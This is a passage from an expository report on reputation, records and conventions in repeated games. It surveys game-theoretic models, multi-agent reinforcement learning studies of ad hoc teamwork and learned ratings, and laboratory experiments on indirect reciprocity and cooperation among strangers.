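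Failure isn't inevitable, since choosing B from the start is also an equilibrium. Wolitzky lists several changes that make reputation effective again: one player is much more patient than the other, players have limited memories, or they observe each other with enough noise that any signal can follow any action. Noise helps because signals that would otherwise follow only an unexpected move also appear in normal play, so a partner gradually learns how the other player reacts to them as well as what it usually does.

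The partner's beliefs about punishment matter too. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Evans and Thomas, 2000) considers games where one outcome is best for everyone and players value the future as much as the present. It shows that a small chance of commitment types can guarantee that outcome only if some of those types would punish as harshly as possible. For players who discount the future, *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* (Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas) shows that a possible commitment to one action still guarantees a minimum payoff, but generally a lower one than against newcomers.

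When two patient agents prefer different conventions, as firms X and Y do, each may hold out, hoping the other will yield. Wolitzky compares this to a war of attrition, which ends when one agent admits that it was never committed.

### When an agent should depart from the expectation

The simplest reason to depart from the shared expectation is better information about a particular partner. A hunter in a hare-hunting population should go after deer with anyone it thinks is more than 75% likely to join in, whatever the average record is.

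An agent may also depart from a shared expectation in order to change it. Suppose a lone deer hunter meets a series of hare hunters who read its personal record and will join it once they are convinced. It gets nothing until they join and 4 per round afterwards, whereas conforming would give it 3 per round. With a discount factor of 0.99, hunting deer gives it a higher discounted total if others start joining within 28 rounds, but with a factor of 0.9, only if they start within two. The attempt harms nobody else, because its partners get 3 from their hares whatever it does, and they gain 1 as well if it succeeds.

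Firm Y could try the same thing by insisting on its own standard against a series of X firms. Success would double its payoff, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it would be worth waiting up to 68 rounds. But an X firm loses 2 in each mismatch, and X firms that finally gave in would get 1 instead of 2. Y may therefore profit from departing from the shared expectation while harming everyone it deals with.

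Both attempts require partners who can respond to the departing agent individually. If strangers see only the average record of a group of 1,000 hare hunters, one deer hunter raises the share of deer hunts to 0.1%, which is too little to convince anyone. The employers in Coate and Loury's model have the same problem because workers can't tell which employer they will meet. An employer that always dealt with the same community could do better. In the example above, when it began accepting unclear results, it would lose 0.16 per minority worker on the first applicants, who had decided whether to train while the old policy was in place. If later applicants knew about the change, it would gain 0.24 on each of them. Coate and Loury note that such an employer, if it understood the situation, would experiment with its standards to test its beliefs.

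Experiments like this also add information to the records. As long as all employers reject unclear results, nobody can observe how many workers would train if employers accepted them. Even an unsuccessful trial may help the next agent decide whether to try.

Departures from a good convention can mislead later readers. Suppose a deer hunter learns that its partner is ill and takes a hare instead. In a first-order record, this looks the same as abandoning a partner in the forest. If records show that agents hunt deer 80% of the time, and harmless entries like this one lower the figure by six percentage points, it falls below 75%. Everyone who relied on the average would then switch to hares, including agents whose partners would have turned up. An agent with a good reason to depart can limit the damage by telling its partner beforehand and, if the record allows it, having the reason entered.

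## Simulations: learning agents that use records or form reputations

A deer hunter deciding whether to trust a new partner needs to estimate only the probability that the partner will cooperate. Software agents often face longer tasks, such as driving through traffic. A partner's strategy then covers thousands of situations, and its record shows what it did in only a few of them. Some researchers have built agents that fill the gaps by comparing the record with a list of candidate strategies, or by practising in simulation before they meet the partner. Others have trained populations of agents from scratch to see whether they begin to use reputations.

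### Choosing among hypothesised types

In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed the problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must work with teammates it has never met, without any prior agreement. Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy later proposed a method based on Harsanyi's types. The agent starts with a list of types its partner might be and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule every time the partner acts. It then estimates how well each of its own possible actions would turn out over the next few rounds, given how each type would react and how probable that type now is. It takes the best action and repeats the process after the partner's next move.

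Because an agent's actions determine what it observes, a mistaken prior can last. Suppose A plays 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives 3. A considers two types of partner: one that always cooperates, and one that plays Trigger, cooperating until A defects and then defecting in every later round. If A looks only one round ahead, it defects whatever its prior. If it looks two rounds ahead, it can get 5 by cooperating now and defecting in the next round. Defecting twice would give it 6 against the unconditional cooperator but only 4 against Trigger. A therefore defects now if it thinks Trigger is less than 50% likely, and otherwise cooperates.

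As long as A cooperates, both types behave identically, so A never learns anything that would change its mind.

| A's prior probability of Trigger | A's total against Trigger | A's total against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 102 | 300 |
| 60% | 200 | 200 |

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy found such lasting effects in their 2015 study. They simulated repeated play of 78 two-player, two-action games and compared ten ways of setting the prior. Some gave every type the same probability, while others computed the probabilities from the game's payoffs. Some of the computed priors had consistent effects across games, so they suggested that designers might not need to set priors by hand. None of the ten priors came from records of earlier partners.

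In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the behaviour of many simulated agents moving around a grid. The network learned a prior from this data without being given a list of types. For each agent, it took a few past episodes as input, condensed them into a short list of numbers and used these to predict the agent's next moves. In the simplest experiment, every agent moved at random with its own fixed probabilities, and the network's predictions came close to those of Bayes' rule with the true distribution of agents as the prior.

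Such a prior fits the population that supplied the data. Suppose agents choose between five moves, and each agent in the training data always repeats one favourite. A network trained on them should predict an agent's next move with near certainty after seeing one. If it then meets an agent that chooses among all five at random, its prediction that the agent will repeat its last move will be right only one time in five. The network also only observed other agents, so it did not have to decide how to treat them or predict how they would react to it.

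### Practising for an unfamiliar convention

Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which several learning agents practise with one another in simulation. In a two-player game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges produces a strategy no opponent can exploit. In a game with several possible conventions, the agents may learn a different convention from the one used in the society they are about to enter. For example, simulated drivers may learn never to crash into each other by all keeping left, although drivers in that society keep right.

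Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave the learner a small sample of what members of the new group had done. Each item in the sample pairs a situation with the action that a member took in it. A few such pairs are far too little to copy a whole strategy from, but if the group is in equilibrium, they may be enough to show which equilibrium it is. During practice, each simulated agent tries to maximise

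expected reward in simulated play + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, and the sum covers the observed actions of the group member whose role it plays. The second term rewards imitation, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets its weight. Because the simulated partners also have this term, the learner practises with agents that are themselves drawn towards the group's convention.

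Forcing the simulated agents to copy the observed actions would be simpler, but it can create false equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and get a reward of 1 for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one of them has to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, but this isn't an equilibrium of the original game because the fifth agent would switch to B if it could. Reducing λ to zero during training avoids this problem, although a constant λ seemed to do no harm in the experiments.

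Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a theorem about a simpler form of learning, in which two players start from some initial strategy and take turns switching to the best response to the other's current strategy. Observations of the group change only the initial strategy, which is set to match the group's behaviour wherever that behaviour was observed. The *basin of attraction* of a convention is the set of initial strategies from which the players end up following it. According to the theorem, using observations never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, and at least some observations enlarge it.

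The theorem assumes that this process always converges and that the game has *strategic complements*, meaning that the closer a partner's strategy is to a convention, the closer one's own best response is to it. For example, suppose hunters visit four valleys, and a hunter does best to hunt deer in all four if its partner hunts deer in at least three, and to hunt hares in all four otherwise. Of the 16 possible initial strategies, only 5 lead to the deer convention. This number rises to 8 if the data show the group hunting deer in one valley, to 12 if they show it in two, and to all 16 if they show it in three. The guarantee doesn't extend to games where a partner's conformity makes a player want to do something else, or to the neural networks in the experiments.

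The first experiment had ten drivers on a grid, each of which could see only nearby drivers and the direction of its own goal. A driver gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Twenty training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. When Lerer and Peysakhovich placed a new driver among nine that had trained without it, the new driver was able to learn which side the others used from 20 observed actions, two for each driver. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 actions drove badly.

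In the second experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so a speaker and listener that had trained separately could hardly communicate. Imitation alone was enough for a new speaker, which only had to match three landmarks with three symbols, but it failed badly for a new listener, which also had to learn to navigate. Combining imitation with self-play worked for both after relatively few observations.

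The third was a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent earned 1 for stepping on a plant, and both agents earned 5 if they stepped on the stag at the same moment. Ordinary self-play did not lead to joint hunting in any run, because early in training a partner rarely turns up and hunting alone earns nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore had to alter the payoffs to train a hunting partner. Learners that observed a moderate number of this hunter's actions often learned to hunt with it. They did almost as well as two hunters trained together, and better than two agents trained together by ordinary self-play. A record of a group with a good convention can therefore help an agent find an equilibrium that it would almost never discover on its own.

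### When the group has not settled

Lerer and Peysakhovich's three experiments all used groups that had already reached a convention. The method could go wrong in other groups, such as the X and Y firms in the previous section. When records were evenly mixed, every X firm used X's standard and every Y firm used Y's, so the two types never matched. A new Y firm that simply counted what X firms do would use X's standard and get 1 from each encounter.

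Suppose the new firm looks for the equilibrium that gives the observed actions the highest probability. The imitation term approximates this calculation. The records rule out the equilibria in which everyone uses the same standard, leaving the one in which each firm chooses its own standard two thirds of the time. If the new firm plays its part in this equilibrium, it will match the X firms in only one encounter out of three and earn an average of one third of a point. Assuming an equilibrium lets an agent predict behaviour in situations the data don't cover, but here the data already contained everything the firm needed.

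Newer methods do not make this assumption. Examples include the Bayesian Reciprocator of 2025 and work published in 2026 that fits models directly to what each member of a group does. The new methods also handle partners who read the newcomer's own record, which the partners in the traffic and stag hunt experiments did not do.

### Joining a population that rates its members

Lin and colleagues study a single learner among opponents with fixed strategies. In their version of the donation game, the donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then posts a rating of the donor, also from 0 to 1. The learner must work out how much to give and what ratings to post. It is not told that a high rating is good, and it receives no bonus for behaving well.

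A gift lowers the learner's payoff immediately and raises it only later, after the recipient has rated the gift and others have read the rating. The learner's ratings of others affect its own payoff through even more steps. Standard reinforcement learning estimates an action's value from the rewards that follow it, and it tends to miss effects this indirect.

Lin and colleagues' learner instead uses public behaviour to fit a model of how each opponent gives and rates. It replays the encounters with these models in place of the opponents and calculates how a slight change in its own strategy would alter its total payoff. The models are smooth functions, so the calculation can trace a gift's effect through every later rating and decision.

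In one experiment, the learner faced an opponent that never gave and another that gave more when its own rating and its partner's were high. Both opponents judged others by a version of simple standing. The learner reached 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as a reference for full cooperation. Three standard methods treated all partners alike and reached 69% to 80%.

Two opponents that followed stern judging were harder to learn to play against. Even a learner with full knowledge of their strategies got only 72% of the reference payoff. With fitted models, the learner came to treat partners differently according to their ratings in 7 of 10 runs, and in those runs it averaged 94% of the payoff achieved with full knowledge. It first had to spend 100 episodes giving random amounts. When it learned only from its normal play, it succeeded in just one run in three. A learner that mostly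 cooperates seldom sees how others react to someone with a bad rating, so its models predict the consequences of defecting poorly. The models also overestimated the learner's payoff by about 1 point per encounter, when the actual payoff was about 3. Small errors in the models added up over the roughly 50 encounters in an episode.

Most of these experiments let the same pairs meet repeatedly. When each agent was the donor to each other agent only once per episode, the payoff in the first experiment fell from 99% to 79% of the reference. The learner still gave different amounts to different partners, but it posted the same rating for all of them. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, its ratings now affected its own payoff only about a fifth as much, because an agent it rated would not be its donor again in that episode. Any record system among strangers faces this problem, since it relies on reports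 from agents that gain little by making them accurate.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) also placed one learner in an established group. Their agent, called COOPER, keeps a rating between −1 and 1 for everyone. It learns how to update these ratings, using its neighbours' opinions and its last two encounters with each partner, and how to act on them. In these experiments, the designers penalised it for straying from its neighbours' average opinion.

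One group consisted of nine agents that defected on anyone with a rating of 0.5 or less. Since everyone started at zero, they would defect on each other indefinitely if left alone. Like the lone deer hunter in the previous section, COOPER kept cooperating with agents that defected, until its rating passed the threshold and they began to cooperate with it. It then rated them highly, and when it had many neighbours, gossip spread these ratings quickly enough to make the others cooperate among themselves.

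In a mixed group, COOPER gave different ratings to unconditional cooperators, conditional defectors and agents that played a version of tit-for-tat. It cooperated only slightly less with the unconditional cooperators, although they would have kept cooperating if it had defected more often. Song and colleagues attribute this to the fact that openly exploiting them would have damaged COOPER's own rating.

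### Learning to use a shared rule

When every agent in a population is still learning, there are no established raters to adapt to. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave such a population all the support that theory recommends. A central observer labelled ten agents by stern judging, and the agents only had to learn whether to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and whether to cooperate with partners labelled 0. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters.

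When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, stern judging did barely better than a rule that labelled everyone bad. An evolutionary model of the same situation predicts about 70% cooperation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the learning agents reached only about 40% cooperation.

Anastassacos and colleagues explain that reputations turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which universal defection is still an equilibrium. Early in training, all the agents behave erratically, so a good label brings little reward and defecting looks better. The learning method may also have made cooperation harder to learn. An agent's estimates depended on its partner's label but not on its own, so it had no direct way to connect cooperating with the better treatment a good label later brought. Lin and colleagues' method addresses this weakness.

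One remedy was to add agents that always cooperated with partners labelled 1 and defected on the rest. Once these made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably adopted the same strategy. Another was to reward each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to as much as 75%, but some agents cooperated only with partners labelled 1 and others only with those labelled 0. Either rule would have worked if everyone had shared it. The population reached 90% cooperation when both remedies were used, with the added agents making up only 5% of it.

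### Learning how to judge

Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central observer. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent labelled the two players, so agents had to learn how to assign labels as well as how to use them. They received no reward for judging. On their own, they stopped cooperating altogether. When half the population consisted of fixed cooperators with good judgement, cooperation among the learners was only 30%. It reached 80% when the learners also had the reward for doing well against themselves.

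The agents in this last experiment settled on image scoring in three quarters of cases, although purely self-interested players have no reason to follow it. But half of the population could not change its behaviour, and the other half had an additional reason to cooperate, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with fixed agents. They placed 400 learners on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and then rated them from 0 to 1. Agents learned to give ratings that would lead their neighbours to treat them better. In return, the designers made every agent care about its own rating by multiplying its payoff by

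β + (1 − β) × rating.

Mutual cooperation was worth 1 to each agent and mutual defection 0. A defector got between 1.30 and 1.37 from exploiting a cooperator, while the cooperator lost 0.33. With β at 0.6, an agent with a rating of zero keeps 60% of what it earns, so a payoff of 1.30 from exploiting a neighbour is worth 0.78 to it. An agent with a perfect rating gets the full 1 from mutual cooperation. When ratings are accurate, the formula itself therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the agents have to learn to rate accurately and to coordinate.

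The results depend heavily on this built-in incentive. With a payoff of 1.30 for exploiting a cooperator, cooperation was 98% when β was 0.5, 82% when it was 0.6 and 15% when it was 0.7. In a similar game, agents that could see ratings but whose rewards didn't depend on them cooperated 95% of the time when defection was less tempting, but never when it was more tempting. Song and colleagues point out another flaw in the formula, which is that it multiplies losses as well as gains, so a cooperator with a perfect rating loses more than one with a rating of zero when a neighbour exploits it.

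Ren and colleagues concluded that their learned ratings generally did better than fixed judging rules, especially when temptation was strong, but their figures only partly support this.

| How agents get their ratings | Temptation 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ratings | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
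| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learned ratings hardly improved on image scoring, and simple standing produced more cooperation at the two strongest temptations. Stern judging failed, as Anastassacos and colleagues had also found, even though it is one of the best rules in evolutionary models where everyone shares the same opinions.

Cooperation also depended on the number of partners. At the lowest temptation, it was 97% with three neighbours and 1% with eight. In a population without fixed neighbours, agents cooperated almost always if they met one or four partners per round, but never if they met eight.

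Song and colleagues removed the built-in link between ratings and rewards, so ten COOPER agents learning together were rewarded only with the payoffs of the donation game (benefit 0.5, cost 0.3). On a network where a few agents had many connections, they cooperated 73% of the time. Agents trained by the same basic learning method without the rating system ended up defecting, and Ren and colleagues' method also did worse than COOPER. Cooperation fell noticeably when COOPER agents couldn't use gossip, and it never developed when they couldn't use direct experience, because nothing then tied the ratings to anyone's behaviour.

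The result is fragile in other ways. After the same amount of training, cooperation was 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to spread through the larger networks. Starting everyone with a perfect rating instead of a neutral one lowered cooperation from 73% to 38%, possibly because ratings could then only fall. Nowak and Sigmund recommended this generous treatment of unknown partners, although their players already knew what a good label meant. When agents could misreport their ratings of others, cooperation fell to 47%.

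### Partners from outside the training population

An agent may learn a way of cooperating that works only with its training partners. The next table shows what the agents in each study had to learn for themselves and whom they met in the final test.

| Study | What agents learned | What the designers supplied | Partners in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | A strategy that fits an observed convention | A sample of behaviour from a settled group | Agents from that group, trained separately |
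| Anastassacos and colleagues | Whom to help, and in some runs how to label | Stern judging in the other runs, fixed cooperators, a reward for doing well against oneself | The agents they trained with |
| Ren and colleagues | Whether to cooperate and how to rate | Rewards that depend on ratings | The agents they trained with |
| Lin and colleagues | How much to give and how to rate | Opponents with fixed strategies | The same opponents |
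| Song and colleagues | Whether to cooperate and how to rate | Honest sharing of ratings in the main experiments | The same rule-based agents, or other learners |

Only Lerer and Peysakhovich tested learners with partners they had not trained with, and in their games nobody could gain by exploiting a partner. The learners in the other studies had many encounters with their eventual partners or with agents learning alongside them. Those studies show that an agent can adapt to a group through practice, which is different from forming a good expectation of a stranger from its record.

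Ren and colleagues examined populations in which some agents don't care about their ratings, as might be true of agents from another developer. At the lowest temptation, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when such agents made up 10% of the population, and to zero when they made up 30%.

In a simulation by Song and colleagues, ten learners on a fully connected network developed a rule that would puzzle an outsider: they lowered a partner's rating by about 1 after cooperating with it and raised it by about 1 after defecting on it. They cooperated with partners rated above −0.3 and defected on those below −0.6. Two agents that follow this rule from a neutral start will both cooperate in the first round, both defect in the second, and keep alternating. Each averages 0.1 per round, half of what steady cooperation would give them.

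A rating under this rule depends on what the rater did last, so it gives no information about the partner's character. Song and colleagues call the rule an equilibrium because a player gains nothing by defecting once and then returning to it. But in the two-player version they analyse, a stranger who always defected would get 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25 per round, which is more than agents following the rule get from each other. A stranger who always cooperated would lose an average of 0.05 per round.

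## Laboratory experiments with people

Song and colleagues' learners had to discover what a rating was for, whereas people arrive at a laboratory with habits and expectations formed elsewhere. Researchers can vary how much participants know about their partners while keeping the game the same, and so attribute a difference in cooperation to the information. In most of these experiments, participants are anonymous students playing for small sums, and a computer keeps the record. Nobody can forge or erase an entry, so the results show how people respond to records they have no reason to doubt.

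### Helping games

Helping games are one-sided donation games played in a laboratory. Wedekind and Milinski (2000) found in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* that donors gave more often to people who had been generous to others. Their experiment lasted only six rounds.

Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, ran a longer version in which donors could see a recipient's last six decisions. Many donors took these into account, mostly by setting a standard for how often a recipient should have helped. Members of the same group came to use similar standards, but groups differed, so a recipient who had helped four times out of six might receive help in one group and not in another.

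Donors in that experiment may have helped people with good records to reward them or to improve their own records. In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated these motives by hiding half of the records. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 6 points and gave the recipient 15. Each student's last five decisions as donor were visible to others during one half of the experiment and hidden during the other. The next table shows how often donors helped.

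| | Recipient's record visible | Recipient's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record visible | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's record hidden | 37% | 32% |

People helped about twice as often when others could see their record. Each additional act of help in a recipient's last five decisions made donors with hidden records about 15 percentage points more likely to help, on average across the five groups, even though these donors had nothing to gain by rewarding anyone. For donors with visible records, the effect was only 9 points. Concern for their own scores led them to help some people with poor records too, as critics of image scoring had predicted.

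Donors helped recipients with hidden records nearly as often as they helped those with visible records, so they did not assume the worst about people they knew nothing about. However, everyone knew that the experimenters had chosen which records to hide. People may be less generous towards a stranger who could have discarded a bad record.

In the 2004 version of the paper, the most profitable score in every group was four acts of help out of five. Students with that score earned an average of 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.9 for those with a perfect score. Four was also the most common visible score, while the most common hidden score was zero. Engelmann and Fischbacher classified 20 of the 80 students as "pure strategists", who never helped when their record was hidden but did so several times when it was visible. A good record from the visible half would have badly misled anyone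 trying to predict how these students treated people in the hidden half.

Only one student never helped, and only four always did. Seinen and Schram had classified 11% of their participants as egoists and 36% as altruists, but people who helped for strategic reasons were harder to identify in their experiment.

Students who helped much more when their record was visible earned more than those who hardly changed their behaviour. Students who rewarded others' good records earned somewhat less than those who ignored them, so it is unclear why people keep rewarding them. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) found in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* that generosity towards strangers paid off only if participants could also punish unhelpful strangers.

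### Repeated dilemmas with changing partners

In a prisoner's dilemma, both partners choose whether to cooperate, so a participant who expects the other to defect may defect in self-defence. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, studied this situation with 160 students at Purdue University. The students played in groups of four, and a computer paired them at random in every round. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another. A student who cooperated gave up 5 points and gave the partner 20. Each student played five games, each with different people, and earned $29.50 on average for a session of about two and a half hours.

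The experiment had four versions, which differed in what students could see or do. In one, students could give up 5 points after a round to make their partner lose 10. Camera and Casari later added sessions with groups of 14.

| Group size | What students saw | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Only their own encounters | 59.5% |
| 4 | Everyone's choices, without names | 58.6% |
| 4 | Everyone's choices, with an identifier for each person | 81.5% |
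| 4 | Only their own encounters, but they could fine partners | 74.2% |
| 14 | Only their own encounters | 23.6% |

Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all the four-person versions, so the theory did not predict these differences. Seeing everyone's choices made no difference unless students could tell who had made them. Each version involved only 40 students in two sessions, and the statistical tests treated their 50 groups as independent even though the same students appeared in several of them. The small differences in the table therefore mean little, but adding identifiers had a large effect.

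Camera and Casari also found that when students could identify one another, they became about 36 percentage points less likely to cooperate with someone who had defected on them, but largely ignored what that person had done to others. Since a student met each group member in about one round out of three, the identifiers may have raised cooperation mainly by letting students recognise people who had cheated them. Camera and Casari did not test a version with identifiers but no histories, so the experiment can't show how much the histories contributed.

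The option to fine partners also increased cooperation, although a selfish player would never give up points to fine someone. Students who cooperated with a partner who defected fined that partner 58% of the time. Of those who did, 76% cooperated in the next round, compared with 47% of those who didn't. Fining seems to have let students punish a defector without defecting against their next partner, though the students who chose to fine may also have been more cooperative to begin with. Both players lost points when one fined the other, so groups that used fines achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, while groups with named records achieved 82%.

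Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had much less success in getting people to cooperate when partners changed. Their groups had 6 or 14 members, the chance of another round was 90%, and cooperating meant giving up 10 points to give the partner 20. With random pairs, cooperation averaged 6.3%, according to Camera and Casari. With fixed pairs, it became the norm as participants gained experience. When Duffy and Ochs switched a cooperative group from fixed to random pairs, cooperation collapsed immediately, and switching from random to fixed pairs raised it again.

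Duffy and Ochs let some participants in the random pairs see information about their partner's past actions or payoffs, but found little evidence that it helped. In an earlier experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000), disclosing part of a partner's history had a large effect on cooperation at first, but cooperation then declined with experience. It averaged 19% across the experiment, falling from 25% in the first two games to 11% in the last three. An experiment as short as Wedekind and Milinski's could miss such a decline.

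Camera and Casari suggest that their own students cooperated more because their groups were smaller, their games were longer and their payoffs rewarded cooperation more. With Duffy and Ochs's payoffs, cooperating to improve one's record is worthwhile only if it brings more than half an extra act of cooperation from later partners on average, compared with more than a quarter with Camera and Casari's payoffs. Both games are forms of the donation game, in which, according to Clark and colleagues' theory, players have no strict incentive to use first-order records. The weak effect of histories in Duffy and Ochs's experiment fits that theory, although beginners' mistakes or pessimism could also explain it.

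### Simple and richer records

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people follow image scoring or the standing rule, which excuses justified refusals. Participants behaved more as image scoring predicts. The standing rule is harder to apply because it requires tracking whom each person refused and what the refused person had done before.

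Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) varied how much of this context donors could see. Some donors saw nothing about the recipient, some saw the recipient's last decision, and others also saw how the person affected by that decision had behaved earlier. Showing the last decision increased helping when helping was expensive. Adding the context increased helping further, whether helping was expensive or cheap. In a later experiment by Swakman and colleagues (2016), people looked for such context and used it in their decisions. People may therefore be able to apply something like the standing rule if they can look up past behaviour in a record instead of having to remember it.

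Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, asked participants for complete strategies. A donor could see whether the recipient had helped last time, and whether the person the recipient faced then had been helpful before that. A strategy specifies whether to help in each of the four possible combinations, so there are 16 strategies. An evolutionary model predicted that only four of these would survive in cooperative populations.

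| Strategy | Recipient helped a helper | Recipient helped a refuser | Recipient refused a helper | Recipient refused a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Punish unjustified refusals | Help | Help | Refuse | Help |
| Punish every refusal | Help | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Punish only justified refusals | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |

More than 75% of participants chose one of the four strategies, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. That figure alone doesn't show that people use the context, because all four strategies reward anyone who helped last time and two of them ignore how the other person had behaved. Comparing two versions with different ratios of cost to benefit gives better evidence for the model, because the mix of strategies changed in the direction that Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted.

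The model predicts that when a helper gives up little relative to what the recipient gains, the population will consist of people who always help and people who punish only unjustified refusals. The other two strategies appear when the helper gives up more relative to that gain. If this is right, people may hold a refusal against someone in one setting and excuse the same refusal in another, even if the record shows the full context in both.

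### Gossip, feedback and experience

Outside the laboratory, people often learn about strangers from others. Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) let participants in a helping game write comments about one another. Readers more often helped people who had received favourable comments. The comments influenced readers even when they could also see the decisions the comments were based on, which should have made the comments redundant. This suggests that a malicious or mistaken comment could do damage even where an accurate record is available.

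Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) studied feedback in a market where a buyer first decided whether to send money to a seller, who then decided whether to ship the goods. Feedback about sellers' past conduct led to substantially more completed trades than anonymous trading, but the market worked better still when the same pairs traded repeatedly. In their explanation, a buyer who takes a risk on an unknown seller generates feedback that mostly helps other buyers, whereas a buyer in a fixed pair can use the experience in the next trade.

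People sometimes reward kindness to others about as readily as kindness to themselves. Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001) compared recipients who could return money only to their own benefactor with recipients who could return it only to somebody else's, and found only a small difference. Camera and Casari's students, who could respond both to how they had been treated and to how others had been treated, relied mainly on their own experience.

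Who can see a person's conduct may matter as much as whether it is visible. Wolitzky describes experiments in Kampala by Habyarimana and colleagues (2007), in which participants decided how much money to give to another person. Participants gave as much to other ethnic groups as to their own when recipients could not identify the giver, but substantially more to their own group when recipients could. Habyarimana and colleagues attribute this to fear of punishment within the group. A record of generosity towards people who can retaliate may therefore be a poor guide to how someone treats outsiders.

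### Measuring which strategies people use

Laboratory data can supply a prior for how newcomers will behave. The best data come from repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed partner, where researchers have tried to estimate what share of people follow each strategy.

One way to learn which strategies people use is to have them specify their strategies, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) did in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Three simple strategies made up the majority: always defecting, tit-for-tat, and Trigger, which economists usually call "Grim". Win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps an action that worked well and changes one that didn't, was uncommon, although some theorists consider it a very good strategy.

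Another way is to infer strategies from what people do. Suppose someone's partner cooperates, defects, and then cooperates twice, while the person cooperates twice and then defects twice. Both tit-for-tat and Trigger predict the first three choices. In the fourth round, tit-for-tat would return to cooperation, whereas Trigger would continue to defect, as the person did. If people depart from their strategy by mistake 10% of the time, the probabilities of these four choices are:

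- Trigger: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656
- Tit-for-tat: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073
- Always defecting: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.008

The researchers do the same for every participant and every strategy on their list. They then look for the population shares and the error rate that make all the observed choices most likely. This reverses the worked example from the start of the report, where the agent already knew the shares.

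Dal Bó and Fréchette compared such estimates with the strategies that participants had specified and found that the method worked fairly well under certain conditions. But it can't distinguish tit-for-tat from Trigger if the partner always cooperated.

The estimates also depend on which strategies are on the list. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) estimated that 55% of participants in one version of an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser (2015) instead estimated that 90% played variants of a strategy called Semi-Grim. A Semi-Grim player usually cooperates after mutual cooperation, seldom cooperates after mutual defection, and cooperates with an intermediate probability if only one player defected, regardless of which one.

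These estimates lead to different advice. Someone who has just defected on a tit-for-tat player should expect a defection in the next round. A Semi-Grim player might still cooperate, and would be just as likely to do so if they had been the one who defected. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) addressed this disagreement by letting participants specify strategies that involve chance. Most did so, but over time their strategies became less random and moved towards tit-for-tat, Trigger and always defecting. A prior estimated from beginners may therefore be wrong for experienced players.

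The mix of strategies also changes systematically with the rules of the game, including the chance of another round. Skyrms's choice between Trigger and constant defection shows why this chance matters. The next table applies that choice to play with a fixed partner, using the payoffs from the two experiments with changing partners. Trigger is the better choice only if the partner's probability of following it exceeds the table entry.

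| Chance of another round | Camera and Casari's payoffs | Duffy and Ochs's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | Never better |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% |
| 95% | 2% | 5% |

When the relationship is likely to continue, even a pessimist should try cooperating, since being exploited for one round loses little compared with what a cooperative partner would bring. Roth and Murnighan (1978) found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely, although cooperation stayed far below 100%. Dal Bó (2005) found that participants cooperated less in games with a known last round than in games of the same expected length without one, so the number of rounds does not fully explain cooperation. Cooperation rates measured in one game are therefore a doubtful prior for a game with a different horizon or different payoffs, even if the same people are playing.

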